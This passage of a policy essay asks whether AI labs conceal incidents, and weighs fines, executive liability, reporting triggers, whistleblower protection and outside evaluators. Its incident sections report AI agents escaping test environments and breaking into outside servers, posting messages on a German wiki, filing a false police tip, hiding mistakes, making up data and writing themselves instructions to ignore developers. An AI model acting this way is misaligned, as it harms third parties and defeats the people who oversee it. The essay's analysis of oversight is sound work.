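The surveys and enforcement statistics suggest that managers take penalties into account. People who recognize an offense and expect others to learn of it say they would be more reluctant to commit it, and plants that expect an inspector tend to pollute less. The evidence is much weaker for Becker's suggestion of catching few offenders and fining them heavily, because managers seem to respond more to the risk of being found out than to the size of the fine.

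The threat of punishment may also have a weak effect on average but a strong one above some minimum level of risk. Smith and colleagues cite a 1989 study of tax compliance by Steven Klepper and Daniel Nagin. Fear of prosecution appeared irrelevant when the researchers assumed that each increase in the chance of prosecution would have a similar effect, but it appeared to be a very powerful deterrent when they allowed for a threshold. If managers respond in the same way, doubling a fine would do little to deter those who never expect to be identified, but a credible chance of being identified might deter them a great deal.

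Formal penalties may also support informal ones. Colleagues learn from the law what to disapprove of, and a manager who is prosecuted can lose their respect as well as his job. But this depends on whether colleagues disapprove of the offence. In the telecommunications unit, managers shamed salespeople who hesitated to falsify results, so the fear of losing colleagues' respect encouraged the deception.

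In the surveys, career rewards and orders from above pushed managers toward offending, although the effect of a supervisor's request was statistically uncertain in the pollution survey. Simpson and colleagues found that sanctions did not offset the appeal of a career benefit, and suggested that companies should reward managers for compliance as well as profit. Such rewards would help when a manager knows that he is hiding something. Neither the surveys nor the enforcement statistics can show whether any penalty would affect a manager who regards the missing result as routine, because a survey question draws his attention to the offense and the statistics include him only if somebody else notices it.

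## What the record at AI labs shows about pressure, delay and disclosure

The companies developing the most advanced AI models compete hard to release them and largely judge for themselves whether the models are safe. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue that such companies are prone to drift toward disaster even if their staff are competent and well-meaning. They believe theirs is the first sustained attempt to apply Vaughan's idea of the normalization of deviance to leading AI labs.

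### Four mechanisms and a missing comparison

Barkett and colleagues trace four mechanisms through Challenger, the 737 MAX crashes and the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators had got used to handling small faults informally instead of reporting them. Two of these, production pressure and structural secrecy, are familiar from Vaughan's account of NASA. Barkett and colleagues stress that enough pressure forces the people urging caution to prove that a product is dangerous. The other two mechanisms are false assurance from past success and the weakening of independent oversight as regulators come to trust the companies they regulate.

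They find all four at AI labs. A few companies are racing one another while the United States and China compete for the lead. Labs treat good scores on standard tests and successful earlier releases as evidence of safety. Several safety researchers have resigned and publicly complained that their labs put products before safety. The labs also write, apply and enforce the policies meant to restrain them.

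Some of these points are stronger than others. The parallel between labs that assess their own models and Boeing's authorized representatives is close. But Barkett and colleagues call this an erosion of oversight while also describing AI governance as embryonic, which implies there was little oversight to erode. The resignations are poor evidence of structural secrecy. If a researcher quits after telling managers about a danger and losing the argument, the managers made their choice knowing about the danger.

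The selection of cases is a bigger problem. Barkett and colleagues chose these three because investigators had documented them thoroughly, which happened because each ended in disaster. Suppose 100 organizations work under all four mechanisms and five suffer a disaster. Someone who studies only those five will find the mechanisms every time and may conclude that they usually lead to disaster, although the other 95 organizations escaped it. Barkett and colleagues concede that their cases show how the mechanisms work, not how often they end in failure. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found signs of normalization in every industry examined, from oil and gas to railways. If the mechanisms are that common, finding them at an AI lab is weak evidence that the lab is heading for disaster.

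Barkett and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Engineers could measure the erosion of an O-ring, whereas it is often unclear whether an AI model's odd behavior is an anomaly. AI labs are also much more aware of the danger than NASA or Boeing was at a comparable stage, and some make their concern part of their brand. Above all, "consistency is not proof". Resignations and repeated changes to safety policies are to be expected in a drifting organization, but also in one that is learning under difficult conditions.

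Barkett and colleagues propose a way to tell learning from drift. A lab that is learning should change its safety policy in response to new safety findings and tighten or qualify its limits, while a drifting lab should loosen them in response to competitors. Researchers would have plenty of policy changes to study. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for example, lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes to the company's policy. Barkett and colleagues left the test for future work, and its results may be hard to interpret because labs release models so often that almost any policy change will come soon after a competitor's move.

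A better test would use what staff wrote at the time. Vaughan had NASA's documents and the House committee had Boeing's emails, but no comparable archive from an AI lab is public. The public record consists of what companies choose to publish, reviews by outsiders the companies admit, staff members' accounts, and testimony. Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told senators in September that policymakers needed reliable facts about what people had actually observed AI systems do (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). Without internal records, any judgment about who decided what at an AI lab is provisional.

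### When the companies knew

When the public learns of an incident months afterward, the company may have detected it late, or somebody there may have known and concealed it, and outsiders may be unable to tell which. The incidents below involved AI agents, which are models that use tools such as a web browser to carry out tasks by themselves.

| Incident | When it happened | When the company knew | When the public learned |
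|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest of six cases that OpenAI reported together | October 2025 | Perhaps not before March 2026 | September 16, 2026 |
| Claude's unauthorized access to an outside system | January 2026 | August 2026 | September 9, 2026 |
| OpenAI agents' use of a German wiki | May 2026 | August 2026 or earlier | Early September 2026 |
| OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face | July 2026 | July 2026 | July 2026 |
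| Claude's false tip to the police | July 18, 2026 | September 28, 2026 | October 9, 2026 |

The January incident was the fourth of its kind to come to light. On July 30, Anthropic had disclosed three cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during security tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), the company blamed a misunderstanding with a testing partner, which had left the test environment connected to the internet. Claude's instructions described the environment as a simulation with no internet access. Structural secrecy explains the misunderstanding well, since each organization could assume the other had checked the connection.

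Anthropic had found those three cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what the model did, but the search missed some transcripts that it should have covered. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff came across the fourth case in August while assembling transcripts for METR. They found it only because METR, an outside organization, was about to read the files. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious. Nobody had noticed the fourth case in the seven months before August, so the delay was late detection, not concealment.

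The false police tip took less time to find. In a July test, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 carried out sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page concerned a real unsolved killing in Philadelphia, and the model submitted the police department's form, falsely claiming to remember seeing someone nearby. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions ruled out destructive submissions but not forms in general. The tip went to spam, and the police never investigated it. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that neither the police nor Anthropic knew of the tip until the company found it in its test logs on September 28.

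Philadelphia police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting a fake murder tip from an Anthropic AI model "unacceptable". The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) said they criticized the company for taking two months to report it, which sounds more like concealment. But 72 of the 83 days between the tip and its public disclosure passed before anyone at Anthropic knew about it. In the remaining 11, the company prepared a report covering several kinds of incident. By the time it published the report, it had also briefed the White House and notified the government agencies involved, so this looks like ordinary slowness. The police had a fair complaint about the first 72 days, because a company that lets a model act on live websites should check sooner what it did there. A penalty for hiding the tip could not have shortened that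 period, although a penalty for failing to look might have.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) also covers cases in which Claude ran commands on an outside server or worked around restrictions on data and tools. Anthropic judged that these had minimal impact and were much less severe than the security incidents. It deliberately withheld the names of the affected organizations and told readers that it did so partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It also suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behavior.

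The best candidate for normalization is the practice of running security tests without a model's usual safeguards, which was behind the more serious incidents. Anthropic ran its security tests without the safeguards it puts on released models, and called this standard for such tests. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it had intentionally left its own safeguards off during the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Testers have a sound reason to do this, because they want to know what a model can do when nothing restrains it. But the practice is safe only while the test environment stays sealed, and a long run of uneventful tests could have led people to stop checking that it was, though whether this happened is unknown. In the same article, a researcher at the think tank GovAI warns that the evaluations labs publish may not reflect how they have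 used their models.

### What OpenAI did not announce

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into servers belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed its part only after Hugging Face had announced a breach, according to the opinion article *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026). Its three writers help AI whistleblowers and openly criticize OpenAI.

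OpenAI's later technical report lists two earlier warnings. In May, agents had used one of the company's internal systems in unexpected ways to communicate, and in early July they had compromised the same system and caused an outage. The sequence resembles NASA's experience with damaged booster seals, but it took only about two months. Calling it normalization would require evidence that someone reviewed the May messages and judged them acceptable. If staff saw a problem but had not fixed it by July, the failure was slowness rather than normalization. Kai Chen, a research lead at OpenAI, later attributed such incidents partly to inadequate security controls and partly to models advancing faster than the company had expected.

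In May, OpenAI's agents turned a German wiki into a message board, and outside researchers later found about 15,000 of their edits by searching the internet. The Next Web's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki* reports that OpenAI already knew about the incident and had declined to disclose it, although it had published general warnings that its models might behave in such ways. Koch and his co-authors add that the company had refused to tell members of Congress about other incidents when they asked. Chief executive Sam Altman said that OpenAI had not been as fast as it would have liked. Slowness could explain an unfinished investigation, but it is a weaker explanation for withholding a known incident, and it does not explain refusing to answer a direct question from members of Congress.

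There is also a more innocent explanation. According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI saw the wiki activity as another instance of misalignment (behavior its developers did not intend) that it had already documented in published research and safety notes. NASA's booster team treated new damage similarly once such damage had become familiar. People who think they have already described a problem may not feel that they are hiding the next example of it. Someone could still have chosen deliberately to keep quiet, for instance if engineers classed the incident as a known problem and an executive was glad to leave it at that. The public record does not show whether the decision was made by senior executives or by people at a middle level.

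It is also unclear whether anyone was entitled to the information. OpenAI said that neither it nor the industry had a clear standard for reporting misalignment. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the company had signed a European Union code of practice with deadlines of five days for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. But those reports go to regulators, not the public, and a dormant wiki full of agents' messages doesn't clearly fit either category. The people who ran the wiki had a stronger claim to know what had happened to their site. Among the incidents made public by December 2026, this one comes closest to concealment by a company, though it falls far short of the destruction of documents at Volkswagen.

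Gizmodo quotes OpenAI as saying it was "past time" to define when and how it shared such incidents. On September 16, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with reports on six more cases in which models concealed mistakes, made up missing data, looked for login credentials they had no permission to use, or put files on the public internet. A model that hides an error from its user makes the company's own monitoring less reliable, but this is not evidence that the company hid anything.

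OpenAI described the six cases as behavior it had observed in the previous six months, but *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) dates the earliest to October. Both can be true if nobody noticed that case until March or later. If someone noticed it immediately, OpenAI waited about 11 months to disclose it. As with the police tip, the date of discovery matters more than the date of the event.

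Under the new procedure, any employee can flag a suspected incident for review. OpenAI promises to publish cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Anthropic, by comparison, published the police tip nine business days after finding it. Complex cases, particularly those involving other organizations, take longer, and legal or security obligations can delay the details of any case. The break-in at Hugging Face and the wiki would probably both have counted as complex, so the fixed deadlines cover the incidents that matter least to outsiders.

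An employee who wants to disclose an incident but is overruled can appeal to senior leadership. An appeal would help if a middle manager were holding back bad news or a team had stopped noticing it, but it offers little protection if senior leaders themselves decide not to disclose. Fortune (2026) reported that some safety researchers were skeptical of a voluntary framework before OpenAI published it.

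Still, the six reports are evidence against simple concealment. OpenAI had no clear legal duty to publish them, they embarrassed the company, and a firm with a policy of silence would have kept them private. Anthropic also volunteered the January break-in and the police tip. OpenAI's disclosure is less impressive because it came within two weeks of the news about the wiki, when outsiders were already searching for more. In Becker's terms, they had raised p, the chance that silence would fail, so even an amoral calculator might have decided to publish first. Outsiders also cannot know how many other cases the company considered and left out.

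### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Outside reviewers can compare what a company tells the public with what it knows, as Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) did for METR in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had argued that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

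They had read the internal version of the report, which contained examples that Anthropic had removed from the public one. Those examples led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic chose what to remove, so the omission was not a result of late detection or drift. It left the public with a better impression of the monitoring than the full report supported.

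Several facts make it less like concealment. The public report has sections on what the company redacts and on the limitations of its monitoring, so readers had some warning. A detailed description of what monitors miss could also help someone evade them. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. A company determined to hide weak monitoring would have used its veto. But the review was fairly light and relied only on the risk report, so the reviewers could not check whether Anthropic's staff had left anything out.

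METR had much better access for a second review, which covered the section on AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic gave METR a private version of the report and extensive other data for the *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR could also disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

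The two sides disagreed about a judgment, and neither accused the other of hiding facts. The episode illustrates the danger of self-assessment, since a company that finds it has crossed a warning threshold may have to take burdensome precautions, and its staff can lean toward the convenient answer without noticing. But it doesn't fit well with the claim that independent oversight of AI is eroding, because the outsiders gained access between one review and the next and published criticism of the company both times.

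### Three dismissals at OpenAI

By October 1, OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team: researchers Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni and program manager Jasmine Wang. Both researchers had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) gives the most detailed account.

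OpenAI said the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information and broken clear policies. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no details and did not connect the dismissals with METR or Hugging Face. The company also said the decision was not about safety concerns or speaking out, according to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026).

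The three published a letter on October 8 disputing this. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, in conversation but not in writing, that the reason was how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni said he had heard that he spoke too much to outside safety organizations. By Wang's account, the company objected to her opening an executive's email, which she could still access because its IT department had not acted on her request to remove her access. The three also denied leaking concerns to the press about whether OpenAI could monitor its new Astra model.

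The two sides may be describing the same conduct. OpenAI's policy on raising concerns lists unauthorized disclosure to third parties as misconduct, and a company that gives outside evaluators access needs some control over what staff tell them. But if someone's job is to brief an evaluator, whether a disclosure is authorized depends on his instructions, which neither side has made public.

The dismissals were deliberate, so drift and slowness don't explain them. Korbak says OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, which places at least part of the decision near the top of the company. It is unresolved whether the purpose was to restrict what outsiders learned. The dismissals cannot have suppressed METR's report on the Hugging Face incident, which came out before them, in late August. The three feared that OpenAI would use the affair to end or limit METR's work,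 but in mid-November the company named METR one of its embedded outside assessors.

Whatever OpenAI's motive, its remaining staff have seen colleagues who dealt with outside safety groups lose their jobs abruptly, for reasons the company will not specify. Even if every allegation is true, a cautious employee may conclude it is safer to say less to the next evaluator. The letter claims that some employees were already afraid to speak up, although its writers had an obvious interest in saying so.

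### Employees who fear the next release

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios in November, draws on interviews with more than two dozen sources familiar with internal debates at OpenAI and Anthropic. They described unreleased models far more powerful than those on sale, and said many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Some thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models altogether. Researchers said they feared executives would choose profit over safety.

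This is a prediction that their leaders will behave as amoral calculators, not a report that they have. The sources were also anonymous, and worried people are more likely than others to talk to a reporter. Still, there were enough sources that it is hard to dismiss them as a few malcontents.

The leaders have heard the warning and repeated it, so structural secrecy is not a simple explanation for the disagreement. Altman endorsed a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist for industry-wide limits on AI development, and Anthropic's head of alignment wrote that progress was becoming too fast to keep safe. NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reported in September that both chief executives wanted a slowdown and that OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public. But several employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks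 were. NASA's senior officials had been in a similar position over the booster seals.

The evidence on production pressure is also mixed. In an interview quoted in the newsletter thezvi, Altman said that OpenAI had paused training of Astra for two weeks and was holding back a larger training run until new safeguards were ready. Gioino reports a second pause in September after another escape. These delays cost money, and a company that cared only about speed would have avoided them. Yet OpenAI still released Astra, although it had found in its own evaluations that the model's written reasoning revealed much less about possible misbehavior than its predecessor's did. This looks like NASA's practice of recording a known weakness, judging it acceptable and flying. It was not concealment, because OpenAI published the finding.

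Both companies told Mills that they were prepared to slow down. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could delay releases, and Anthropic cited a recent model whose training it had postponed to improve security. One option discussed was keeping the most powerful models for internal use only, but an Anthropic spokesperson cautioned that this does not make a model safe. Internal use could also make problems harder for outsiders to discover. Hugging Face detected the break-in on its own servers, and independent researchers found the wiki by searching the internet. If a model and its mistakes stay inside the lab, the public will depend on the company's staff to notice the mistakes and on its managers to report them.

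## What could deter concealment at AI labs

Volkswagen and Boeing were old industrial companies with many layers of management between the board and the engineers. The leading AI labs are younger and much smaller, and at several of them a founder still decides how fast to train and release models. Staff receive much of their pay in shares, and unhappy researchers can often find work at another lab.

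### Whether a penalty reaches the people who decide

In some ways, these differences should increase pass-through. A founder who sets the pace himself cannot easily blame a distant division, and a warning is less likely to be weakened in summaries when it passes through fewer layers. If he owns a tenth of the company, he bears $100,000 of a $1 million fine. But not every lab leader has such a stake. Altman told a Senate hearing in 2023 that he owned no shares in OpenAI.

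For everyone else, equity may have the opposite effect from the one a legislature wants. Suppose an engineer holds $5 million of shares in a lab worth $500 billion. She owns 0.001% of the lab, so fining it $1 million costs her $10. But if disclosing an incident would cut the lab's value by 2%, disclosure would cost her $100,000. If outsiders have a 20% chance of uncovering a cover-up, and exposure would cut the lab's value by 5%, silence costs her only $50,000 on average. She gains from silence unless exposure would cut the lab's value by more than 10%, and she may be able to sell some shares before anyone finds out.

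Easy moves between employers can also either discourage concealment or help it persist. Someone with other job offers can object with less fear of losing her job, unlike the telecommunications salespeople who complied because they needed the work. But she can also leave before a concealed problem surfaces, and if the people who object keep leaving, those who remain will be the ones who object least. Even at a lab where engineers report directly to the founder, leaders may not know what is happening, because AI agents produce far more transcripts than anyone can read.

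It is often unclear who decided what at a lab, so a measure against concealment is more useful if it works under more than one explanation of how concealment happens.

| Measure | If leaders choose silence | If a middle manager chooses it | If nobody sees a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine on the developer | Weak at today's maximums | Weak, unless leaders respond by checking more closely | Weak, for the same reason |
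| Personal liability for executives | Potentially strong | Gives leaders a reason to check | Helps only if failing to look is an offense |
| Fixed reporting triggers | Make silence a clear breach | Leave him less discretion | Strong, if someone or something records the event |
| Whistleblower protection | Strong, if a subordinate knows and objects | Strong, if the board wants to hear | None until somebody notices |
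| Outside reviewers | Useful while the lab cannot shut them out | Useful, because they can bypass him | Strong while they still see with fresh eyes |
| Easier targets and independent safety staff | Weak, because leaders can reverse them | Strong, because he has less to hide | Moderate |

### Fines under three state laws

Three states have passed similar laws on advanced AI. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has been in force since January 2026. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* both take effect on January 1, 2027, though some of the Illinois act's main duties start a year later. All three laws require large developers to publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report "critical safety incidents" to the state.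 They also prohibit materially false or misleading statements by these developers about catastrophic risk.

The laws cover "frontier models", meaning those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A lab that builds an equally capable model with less computing is not covered. The fines apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and the other two states allow $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Only a state's attorney general can sue for these penalties.

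None of the three laws makes an executive or employee liable for the company's violation. New York's definition of a "person" includes individuals, but an individual would be liable only if he were the developer himself. New York and Illinois require companies to name three contacts to answer the state's inquiries.

In the earlier example, silence was worth $100 million to a firm that had a 20% chance of being caught. Deterring it would take a fine of $500 million, 500 times the $1 million maximum for a first violation. Under that maximum, the firm would still gain $99 million even if the state caught every concealment. New York originally allowed maximum fines of $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, but those would also have been much too low.

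The fine is only part of what a lab risks with a violation. A lawsuit could expose internal emails and frighten customers, and a lab that presents itself as the responsible choice has more to lose than most companies. These risks may make leaders careful about a plain lie, but they are unlikely to matter much when a truthful report would delay an important release.

The ban on false statements exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. The exemption doesn't cover a team that sincerely but carelessly claims its model is safe, so the ban can apply to some cases of normalized deviance that a law against deliberate deceit would miss. But it can deter only people who think their belief might be wrong.

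A company also breaks these laws if it doesn't follow its own framework, which gives it a reason to promise little. But it must publish any material change to the framework within 30 days, with a justification. Over several years, those justifications could provide evidence for the test Barkett and colleagues proposed of whether labs change their policies because of safety findings or because of competitors.

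### Making executives answer personally

Lawmakers have tried to deter concealment in other industries by threatening top executives with punishment. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required the chief executive and finance chief of each listed American company to certify its financial reports. An executive who willfully certifies a false report faces up to 20 years in prison. Richard Scrushy of the hospital company HealthSouth, the first chief executive charged under this provision, was acquitted in 2005, although all five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to fraud.

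The act may still have changed behavior. Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys reported in 2008 that companies manipulated their accounts less after it passed, but did more to raise their reported earnings by other means, such as cutting research or advertising. Managers were still under pressure to meet earnings targets and had found a safer way to do it. Certification was introduced alongside stricter audits, when memories of Enron were fresh, so nobody can say how much of the change certification caused.

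The United Kingdom's Senior Managers Regime, which began with banks in 2016, bases liability on a manager's job rather than on a signed document. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. Regulators can fine or ban a manager if the bank breaks a rule in his or her area and they show that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. Most firms told the regulator in a 2020 review that the regime had improved conduct, but firms have an incentive to give their regulator a favorable answer. Penalties have been rare. In one of the first, regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, about £642,000 in 2018 for trying to identify the author of an anonymous letter.

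Under the responsible-officer doctrine in American food and drug law, a court can convict an executive who had the authority to prevent a violation and did not, even if he neither took part in it nor knew about it. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president, who had been fined $250 over rats in a warehouse. Later cases brought harsher penalties, including three months in jail for two executives of an Iowa egg company after a salmonella outbreak. Prosecutors have used the doctrine too rarely for anyone to measure its effect.

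General evidence on whether the threat of punishment deters individuals is mixed. Vaughan cites a 1995 study that followed white-collar offenders for more than ten years and found that prison had not made them less likely to offend again. The study does not show whether their sentences deterred other people. She also cites research by James March and Zur Shapira, who found that managers pay particular attention to how bad an outcome could be. A small chance of prison might therefore deter an executive more than Becker's formula implies, though the inspection studies suggest that the likelihood of punishment matters more than its severity.

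An obvious objection to personal liability is that executives who are liable only for what they knew have a reason not to ask questions. Scrushy's defense was that his subordinates had deceived him. The British and food-and-drug rules partly avoid this problem, because an executive who never asked may have failed in his duty. A similar rule for AI labs could require a named executive to certify each quarter that the company had searched its agents' records for serious incidents and reported what it found. Signing could remind the executive of the law at the right moment, as Arlen and Kornhauser recommend, but there is little reason to rely on the signature alone. A well-known 2012 paper claimed that people report more honestly if they sign a form before filling it in, but the same researchers later could not replicate the result, and the journal retracted the paper.

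People may also stop writing things down. Investigators understood what happened at NASA and Boeing only because engineers had written frankly. AI labs' computers can still automatically record what an agent did, and a law could require labs to keep those records whatever they contain. But the law could not so easily preserve a conversation in which two managers agreed that an incident was too minor to mention. A sensible compromise would hold executives liable and protect engineers who promptly report their own mistakes. Barkett and colleagues recommend anonymous, no-fault reporting of this kind, modeled on a system that American pilots use.

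### Reporting deadlines and who decides what is serious

A fixed trigger requires a report whenever a specified event happens, whether or not anyone thinks it matters. In principle, this is the best legal answer to normalization. The NASA team knew its seals were damaged but didn't think they were dangerous, so a rule that required reporting any damage would still have applied.

The state laws set firm reporting deadlines but are vague about what triggers them. California gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, which can begin once the developer has learned enough to reasonably believe that an incident occurred, so a company there cannot gain time by postponing its formal conclusion. All three states require a warning within 24 hours if lives are at immediate risk.

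Most of the definition covers disasters. An incident counts if someone dies or is injured because a model escapes control or because someone steals or tampers with its weights (the numbers that determine how it works). It also counts if a catastrophic risk comes about, which generally means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Neither the break-in at Hugging Face nor the false police tip came close to meeting these criteria.

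Only one category requires no physical or financial harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. It excludes behavior in tests designed to provoke it, and the deception must show "materially increased catastrophic risk". A case OpenAI published in September shows how much this leaves to judgment. Fried and Sabin report that OpenAI found an unreleased model had added instructions to 27 of its own working summaries, including directions to ignore messages from developers. The lab's own staff must decide whether this materially increased the risk of a catastrophe, and they may have seen many similar cases and stopped worrying about them.

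A better reporting trigger would be an event that logs can record. For example, a law could require a report whenever an agent gains access to an outside system without permission, or whenever someone turns off a monitor during a test. A middle manager would then find it hard to dismiss an event as minor, and a leader who kept quiet would be breaking a clear rule. The violation would also be easier for prosecutors to prove.

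A broad reporting trigger could overwhelm a small state office with thousands of trivial reports, much as 60,000 parts overwhelmed NASA's reviewers. The rules would also work only if labs looked for the events. California's deadline runs from discovery, so a lab that never reads its logs never has to report. Lawmakers could set a second deadline, perhaps 30 days after the event, for labs to search their records. That deadline would have passed well before Anthropic found the false police tip.

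The public might still not learn what a lab reported, because all three states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws and plan to publish only anonymized totals. Confidentiality makes it easier for a lab to be candid with the state, but it weakens the informal sanctions that mattered most to managers in the surveys.

### Protecting employees who speak up

If leaders decide to hide something, the best hope of exposing it is often a subordinate who knows and objects. California protects "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish these employees for reporting a concern to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with power to investigate. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its work poses a specific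 and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk.

The protection is fairly strong where it applies. If an employee shows that his disclosure contributed to his dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed him anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and share its reports every quarter with directors and officers, except any accused in the report. Such a channel could have carried a warning past Volkswagen's heads of engine development to the board. Illinois copied much of the scheme, but not the burden-of-proof rule. New York's act has no whistleblower section.

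Where it does not apply, an employee must rely on more general whistleblower laws. California's list of people to whom employees can make protected disclosures leaves out journalists and, more importantly, outside evaluators. OpenAI's dismissed researchers say the company objected to their contact with outside safety groups, including METR. Even if they are right, this part of the law would not clearly have protected those conversations. Adding approved evaluators to the list would be a small change that would protect employees whose job is to brief them.

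Whistleblower protection only limits what an employee loses by reporting. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) found that employees exposed 41% of frauds in health care, where a whistleblower can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, but only 14% in other industries. Health care differs in other ways too, but the gap is large. None of the three AI laws offers a reward. Even if they did, a share of a $1 million fine would hardly compensate a researcher for giving up $5 million in stock.

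Whistleblowing does little against normalization, because nobody reports what seems ordinary, though a newcomer may speak up before he gets used to it.

### Reviewers and auditors inside the lab

Outsiders can look for problems without waiting for a complaint. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, which testing the model alone does not reveal. Apollo wants to do embedded evaluations itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but its point about timing is sound.

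The labs have started to let such reviewers in. In September, OpenAI's president signed a White House accord in which companies promised to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. President Trump called its commitments "morally binding", Koch and his co-authors report, meaning that no court will enforce them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explained that the company could not publish everything relevant to safety and would instead let outsiders examine the evidence and publish their conclusions.

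Anthropic has given six METR researchers company laptops, office space and roughly the same tools as its own risk-assessment teams. It cannot veto what they publish, but it can demand redactions in a few categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. The most useful term, quoted in a Ukrainian news report (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*), lets METR say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. METR (2026) did something similar for an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, reading the unredacted version and assessing the scope of the cuts and the reasons for them.

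OpenAI gave narrower tasks to each of four organizations: Apollo Research, the nonprofit Transluce, METR, and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models. Six people from Apollo will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine efforts to align or control them, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, all four publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Apollo also secured the right to explain publicly how its access was limited.

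Altman called employee-like access "a great idea" in September, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised OpenAI for its choice of assessors and for acting without being forced to, but thought it had retreated from Altman's pledge. The difference matters for concealment because a reviewer who isn't limited to a fixed task may come across things that the company didn't expect to be relevant and nobody thought to show him. Anthropic's own staff found the January break-in while preparing files for METR.

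Either arrangement makes it harder for a middle manager to filter bad news, and gives a team that has grown used to a problem a chance to hear that it is abnormal. Neither offers much protection against leaders determined to hide something. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too small and too close to the company's staff, and Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it works in a research center that also hosts lab staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with ties that close would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

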